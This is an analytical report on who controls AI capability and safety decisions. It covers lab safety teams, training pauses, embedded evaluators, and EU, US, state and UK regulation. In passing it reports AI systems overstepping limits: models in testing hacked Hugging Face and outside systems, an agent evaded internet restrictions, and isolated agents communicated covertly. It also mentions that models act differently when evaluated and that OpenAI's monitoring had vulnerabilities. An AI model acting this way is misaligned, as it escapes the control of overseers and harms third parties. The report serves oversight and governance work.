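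The original pledge, a fifth of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2023, was equal to only about 2 percent of its capacity in 2025. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has put the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 in 2025, which makes the pledged fifth 0.04 gigawatts. The pledge may also have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the share larger.

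A safety team that doesn't control compute can still test finished models, design monitoring systems and put its objections in writing, but it can't run large experiments on the newest models unless someone else gives it the chips. Suppose a team needs 500 chips for two weeks to find out whether a safeguard works, and the company plans to release the model in three weeks. If research managers spare it only 100 chips, the test takes ten weeks.

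The result then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the company releases a model unless the safety team has found a problem, whoever refused the team chips has in effect approved the release. If the company can't release a model without evidence that the safeguard works, refusing the chips delays the release, so research managers have a reason to lend them. A safety team may therefore gain more from a rule requiring such evidence than from a promised share of compute.

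OpenAI has moved towards such a rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, states that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. During the August pause, Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

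The new monitoring adds about 20 percent in compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The figure happens to match the old Superalignment pledge, but this compute is tied to each run and grows with it, so managers can't easily divert it. It is used to monitor today's models, whereas Superalignment was supposed to find ways of controlling much more capable ones, so a company could meet every monitoring requirement and still neglect that research.

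### Who made the decisions of 2026

Test results suggested that Astra was near the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development. On 7 August the company paused internal work on the model until it met stricter security controls, and the work was still paused on 18 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Evaluators produced the results that prompted the pause, and a rule OpenAI had written long before it had Astra to sell called for some response, but executives decided what that response would be.

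OpenAI was also under strong outside pressure, since the Hugging Face attack had become public a few weeks earlier. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI said its new measures were not solely a response to the attack. OpenAI has not disclosed what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, or whether the Foundation's committee would have stopped the work if management had not.

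The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is similar. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped plans for an October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Safety evidence therefore mattered, but OpenAI was under other pressures that week. It was preparing to sign the White House accord and dealing with another training pause, after an agent had got around its internet restrictions. We don't know whether the test results would have been enough without those pressures.

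In late August, Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and transferred about 150 product engineers. Executives must at least have approved these decisions, because a safety team can ask for a training environment to be shut down but has no power to take engineers from another department. Anthropic was also under pressure, having disclosed a month earlier that its own models had broken into outside organisations' systems. The public record does not show who first proposed either step, or whether safety staff had asked for more.

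In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Semafor reported in February 2026 that, under version 3.0, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues in the new policy that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on. It also presented the revision as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

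Anthropic's leaders had the authority to make this policy change, because under the previous rules the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them. The change also made later pauses more discretionary. When Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November, it was in a close race, and the new policy might well have let it continue, so management could presumably have chosen a four-week delay or none.

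All these examples except the change of policy are cases where the company slowed down, which biases the sample. Cases where safety staff asked for a delay and executives refused would help show how much power the staff have, but companies don't announce those. Leike's complaint about compute comes close, but he made it after resigning.

### Safety staff inside the team, or outside it

Many safety problems start early, in the choice of training data or in what a training environment rewards. A safety researcher who works with the capability team can object while the model is still easy to change. A reviewer who first sees the finished model can only approve it, refuse it or ask for safeguards around it. People on the team also know which results surprised the team and which tests it skipped, and little of this gets into a report.

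Being close to the work isn't enough to prevent incidents, though. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, models in training had found a way onto the internet about two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. A team at the company noticed that agents in separate test environments were communicating with each other, but the attack still happened. Staff on a capability team also share its deadlines and may come to see its recurring problems as normal.

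NASA had this trouble with the space shuttle. In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the damage, but the mission's managers did not obtain any. Foam had broken off on earlier flights without disaster, and the managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue. On 1 February the shuttle broke up during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

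The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff lacked independence and relied on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. The programme's managers were responsible for cost and schedule but could also waive technical requirements, and had done so for more than 3,000 critical items. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the requirements, have sole power to waive them, and verify separately that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

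NASA created a version of this in 2005 and changed it a year later. Since then, senior engineers and safety officials at its field centres have had the authority to challenge a programme's decisions. The programme doesn't pay them, and they can take a disagreement up to NASA's administrator.

The arrangement had an early test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they were still worried about foam. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well. The officials' independent authority did not stop the launch, but it made their disagreement explicit and forced Griffin to accept the risk in his own name. During Columbia's last flight, the engineers' concerns never reached that level.

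The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, which is weak evidence that the reform worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68 percent chance of completing 22 flights safely without any reform. The reform also did not fix the agency's management problems. In 2024 NASA brought Boeing's Starliner capsule home without its crew after thrusters failed on the way to the space station, and an investigation published in February 2026 criticised managers' decision-making on the flight.

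An AI company that copied the board's proposal would give one office control over the capability thresholds and their tests, and sole authority to waive safeguards. The office would have its own compute, from a budget that the head of research did not control. None of the three companies in the table has described such an office. The office would also have a harder job than NASA's engineers, who had detailed requirements to enforce, because it would still be working out what a sufficient safeguard is.

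In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, applies a risk management model common in banking, which offers a way to combine embedded and independent staff. Research and product teams are responsible for the risks they create, so some safety researchers belong on those teams. Separate risk and compliance staff set standards, give advice and challenge the teams' judgments, but they answer to management. Internal auditors, who report to the board, check whether both groups do what they claim.

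The model is useful mainly for spotting a missing role. OpenAI's advisory group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer advise, challenge or decide, so they fall on the management side. An internal auditor would check whether the evaluators had enough time and chips, whether anyone had changed a threshold after seeing the results, and whether the promised monitoring was running, but would not judge how dangerous Astra was. Schuett acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on how well the model works, and an audit team that doesn't understand the technology can give a board false confidence.

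### Evaluators from outside

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with about the same access as employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither company was legally required to do this. In principle, the evaluators would be as independent as auditors and have some of an insider's knowledge.

The companies and the evaluators then argued over who would control the reports. On 5 October both companies still wanted strict editorial control, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, although Anthropic's position appeared to have softened within days. OpenAI denied seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its principles for assessors, published in September, included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors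 should test*).

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

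METR's first assessment under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers learned roughly which kinds of evidence the redactions affected, but they couldn't check the reasoning, so they had to trust METR, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic.

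Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Accenture's independence is open to question. Anthropic is paying for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

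OpenAI named its evaluators a month later, in the same week that California sued it over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four evaluators. The terms below come mostly from the announcements that thezvi collects and criticises in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
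| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether monitoring would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
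| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is much less than employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved. thezvi also points out that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which would be the internal auditors' job in Schuett's model.

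Even limited access can reveal real problems. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The time reviewers get also matters a great deal. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and left much of their analysis to AI agents with poorer judgment than their own, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

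Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

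## How governments divide the two controls over AI

In the European Union, the United States and Britain, AI companies still decide how quickly to train more capable models. Governments have mostly adopted safety controls, such as testing, audits and incident reports, and have spread them across many bodies. Their few capability controls can keep chips or finished models from certain buyers, but they don't limit what an American developer may train in the United States.

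### The European Union

The European Union comes closest to giving both controls to one office. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations over the AI Act. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office.

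The process starts with the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It can move the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

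Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce any risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act contains little on malicious misuse, while the code includes extensive measures against it.

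These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the developer to reduce a risk. If that isn't enough, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the start of December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for four months, too short a time to show how firmly it will use them.

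A developer under investigation can also offer to take particular precautions, and the Commission can make that offer binding, which would in effect create a conditional rule for one company.

One office therefore decides which models need extra safeguards and checks that they have them. Its staff can use test results to judge whether the threshold is set correctly, the kind of coordination that supporters of joint control want. But the office can't stop a training run or limit its size. If it withdrew a model from the market, European customers would lose access, but the developer could still use it for its own research elsewhere. The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the market, and it places weaker constraints on models in internal testing, as OpenAI's were when they hacked Hugging Face.

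The AI Office promotes AI as well. It belongs to the Commission's digital department, which helps European start-ups get computing power, and some of the office's staff work on innovation. If Carrigan is right that the problem comes from taking conflicting stances toward the same companies, the conflict may be mild, because most developers above the threshold are American. It would be stronger with a European developer such as France's Mistral. The commissioners settle internal disagreements collectively, and companies can challenge their decisions in the EU's courts.

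The office also shares its work with national authorities, which police many of the products that companies build on models. Suppose a Spanish company builds a recruitment agent on an American model, and the agent starts breaking into applicants' email accounts. The Spanish authority would investigate the product, the AI Office would investigate the model, and each might need information the other had. Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents to make this division of responsibility less clear and to delay action. Most of the Act's rules for recruitment tools and other high-risk products will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so until then a national authority would have fewer rules to enforce.

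### The American federal government

The U.S. Commerce Department has separate bodies for capability and safety controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models. Both answer to the Secretary of Commerce, who could in principle coordinate them.

In practice the two controls affect different developers. Chip controls limit the capability of developers in China and some other countries, while American developers can buy as many chips as they can afford. CAISI works mainly with those American developers, and it has no power to make them do anything. The chip controls may give American companies a longer lead over foreign rivals, and the companies could use that time for safety work, but nobody at Commerce can require them to.

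In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a voluntary system that would let the government examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Commerce also has a duty to promote the industry. Under a presidential order of July 2025, it runs a programme to help American companies sell packages of chips, models and software abroad. The department that restricts chip exports is therefore also supposed to increase AI exports, much as the old offshore agency both regulated drilling and leased the seabed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of these chips, advises the president on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

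The federal government can block some AI products. The maker of a medical device that uses AI has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective before selling it, and the agency can later order a recall. The FDA had authorised more than 1,250 of these devices by early 2025, about three quarters of them in radiology, according to Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A program that reads X-rays therefore needs federal permission, while a frontier model that might be able to carry out cyberattacks does not. But the FDA's job is easier than regulating frontier models would be, because most of the devices do one narrow task and its reviewers can still judge how well they do it.

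### What the White House accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, is one page long. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control that each company should set up:

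- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board oversees everything and receives reports from both sets of checkers.

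This resembles the three lines of defence that Schuett recommends, with an outside auditor added. But each company can choose its own auditor, and the accord does not specify a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet regularly to write the standards themselves.

As Gan notes, none of this limits the pace of development. The accord is also unenforceable, although it mentions that its measures could later become law. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord.

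On 3 December, administration officials met the signatories to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then. So for the first month, an auditor may have no agreed standard to check the controls against.

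### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force could in principle resolve disputes between federal bodies, since it reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. Trump named four leaders, including Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The others run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the government's personnel office, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. None comes from Commerce, which has both the chip controls and the model evaluators.

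The Force had adopted its charter by 15 October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Under the charter, the Force is to review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". No existing federal law was written to limit the size or speed of a training run, so the Force is unlikely to recommend a capability control unless it goes beyond its charter. Its report is due in February 2027.

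The Force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It can't punish companies that don't report incidents, but some of its leaders can in their other jobs. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can sue companies that deceive consumers.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It will coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI and act as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. At its request, prosecutors should notify it when they want to open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This could keep offices from interfering with each other's work, but it also gives political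 appointees an early chance to discourage a case. The task force is also supposed to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", so it has a milder version of the dual mandate.

### State laws on safety

Several states have gone further than the federal government by requiring some safety work. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee the developers.

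The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would also have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was conditional, because better safeguards could have made the same model lawful. The final law omits it. Developers who break the reporting rules face fines of up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for later ones, far less than the EU can impose.

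Illinois has the strictest requirement for outside checks. From 2028, large frontier developers must have an annual independent audit of how they handle catastrophic risks. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this law with others on the subject. The Illinois auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the law doesn't name anyone to decide which auditors qualify. If developers hire and pay the auditors themselves, it will also be hard to say what financial independence means.

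In September 2026, California took nearly the opposite approach to Illinois, which will require audits by people whom nobody has approved. California's SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate organisations as independent verifiers if they show expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want to act as verifiers must have this designation by 2028, but no developer has to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

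Connecticut's pilot programme will approve up to five verifiers. To encourage companies to volunteer, it will let those that pass the verifiers' checks use the result to support their case if they are sued. An Ohio bill would let the attorney general license verifiers and revoke the licence of any verifier that lost its independence or used obsolete methods.

Two federal proposals would create a national system of audits by licensed verifiers, with a check every six months. The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would have the Commerce Department license the verifiers. A draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give most of that job to CAISI and override some state laws on AI. It would also protect verifiers from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, which would remove one of the few things that might make them careful.

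### Who should license, pay and dismiss a verifier

Kalkar and colleagues think lawmakers are moving faster than the design of these systems justifies. Their main proposal is to separate approving verifiers from choosing and paying them. An oversight body would decide who qualifies, review the quality of their work and remove those who fail. It would not evaluate AI systems itself. A fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, assign a verifier to each job and pay it. The administrator would be part of the oversight body but have its own governing board, which would exclude companies and verifiers.

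Under this scheme, a developer whose product needed checking would pay its fee into the fund. Qualified verifiers would submit plans describing what they would test, how they would test it, and what access they needed, and a committee with fixed terms would choose among them. The developer could object if the chosen verifier had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a different one. The fund would pay the verifier for completing each stage of the work, so the verifier would earn the same whether the product passed or failed.

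If the developer refused to hand over information, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The verifier could also report that it didn't have enough evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a developer would gain by withholding whatever might make its product fail. If the developer disputed the findings, a panel of other verifiers could repeat the work with money from a protected reserve.

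Several existing bodies work partly like this. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress made public companies pay a fee to support a board that inspects their auditors. Drug companies have paid fees for the FDA's reviews of their products since 1992. But those fees come with target dates, which can pressure reviewers in the way the NRC's new deadlines do. A fund for AI verifiers would need to avoid that pressure.

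The proposal does less to address the shortage of qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many evaluators know developers' staff socially and share their views about which risks matter. Separating the funding would not change that. The scheme also needs an oversight body, a fund administrator, certifiers for individual evaluators and institutes to validate the tests, and most of these don't exist yet or have no mandate for the job.

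Audit findings can also go out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the verifier tested. They also cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading companies. At that rate, a company would release about six models between Illinois audits, or three between audits under the federal proposals. An annual audit can show the public whether a company has good procedures, but its findings can't cover most of the models people are using.

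They also want verifiers to assess much more than catastrophic risks, including effects such as how an AI tutor changes a classroom. The lead authors work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from a wider market, and spreading scarce experts more thinly could weaken the checks on the most dangerous models. Their strongest argument for the broader scope is that testing a model alone often can't show what will happen once a school or an employer uses it.

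Even a perfectly independent verifier would hold neither of the two controls. Kalkar and colleagues want its findings to serve as evidence for regulators, courts and insurers, who would decide how to respond. For frontier models in the United States, it isn't clear which regulator that would be. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would allow the government to act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from an AI-enabled biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause \$1 billion of damage. The bill would at last connect the evaluators to someone with the power to intervene. But if the evidence of danger appeared only when the harm was close, the government might have very little time to act.

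### The United Kingdom

Britain has probably put more effort into evaluating frontier models than into regulating them. It set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests models for dangerous capabilities and looks for ways around their safeguards, often before release. It has no statutory powers, so it depends on developers to give it access and can't make them act on what it finds.

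Rost uses a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. An overseer must be able to see what a company does, make the company justify it, and impose consequences if the answer is inadequate. Rost judges that the FDA can do all three. The AI Security Institute gets some of the information when companies agree to provide it, but it can't compel an explanation or impose a penalty.

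This weakness may help the institute get access. A developer has less reason to hide a model from people who can't delay its release, and company engineers may speak more freely to them. If the institute gained the power to block a model, it would probably also need a legal right to information, because developers would become more guarded. Better access would not solve every problem because, as Rost notes, recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour.

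The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also encourages companies to build data centres in Britain and to use more AI. The same minister answers to Parliament for both the institute and the promotion of AI. The conflict between these responsibilities matters less while the institute only gives advice, since a minister who wants a developer's investment doesn't have to overrule anyone. But no law protects the institute, so a minister could change its mission or cut its budget fairly easily. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but these have not become law.

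No British body limits AI capability. The government can restrict exports of sensitive technology, but this gives it little influence over AI because Britain doesn't manufacture the most advanced chips. If promoting AI conflicted with making it safer, the science minister would settle most of the disagreements and the prime minister would settle the rest.

### Where the powers stop

The EU governs both controls jointly, although its capability control covers only the European market. The American federal government has separate, largely unconnected bodies, since one restrains foreign developers and the other advises domestic ones. California, New York and Illinois have safety controls but no capability controls that could conflict with them. None of these governments has two regulators bound by a conditional rule. The EU's power to make a developer's promises binding is the nearest equivalent,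 and it would apply to one company at a time.

No public body has clear authority to cap, slow or stop a training run, which is the most obvious gap. No regulator can require a developer to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research. Developers' internal use of their own models also gets little supervision, even though the worst incidents of 2026 began with such use. Company management still decides all these matters.

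Voters might accept stricter limits than governments have tried. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 86 percent of Americans favour compulsory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if this slows AI development. People often support a sacrifice in principle but dislike it once they have to make it, so the figure may overstate support for an actual delay.

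Other countries have similar gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report with many contributors from Chinese companies and universities, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in setting up institutions but weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and a similarly small share had them for controlling how companies deploy AI.

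The problem in the worked example, where two powerful regulators undermine each other, is still hypothetical. But governments that want a capability control will have to decide which body should run it, and several of the obvious candidates already have a duty to promote the industry.

| | Who can limit capability | Who can require safety work | Does either promote AI? | Who settles conflicts | Type of arrangement |
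|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office, by taking a model off the EU market | AI Office for models; national authorities for many products | Yes, the AI Office | The commissioners, then the EU's courts | Joint, but without power over training |
| United States (federal) | Bureau of Industry and Security, for chips sold abroad | Nobody for frontier models; CAISI's tests and the accord are voluntary | Yes, the Commerce Department | Secretary of Commerce, then the president | Separate |
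| California | Nobody | The state, for safety plans and incident reports; verification is voluntary | Not under these laws | State courts | Safety control only |
| Illinois | Nobody | The state, through annual audits from 2028 | Not under this law | State courts | Safety control only |
| New York | Nobody | Department of Financial Services and the attorney general, from 2027 | Not under this law | State courts | Safety control only |
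| United Kingdom | Nobody | Nobody for frontier models; the AI Security Institute tests them by agreement | Yes, the institute's parent department | Science minister, then the prime minister | Evaluation without either control |
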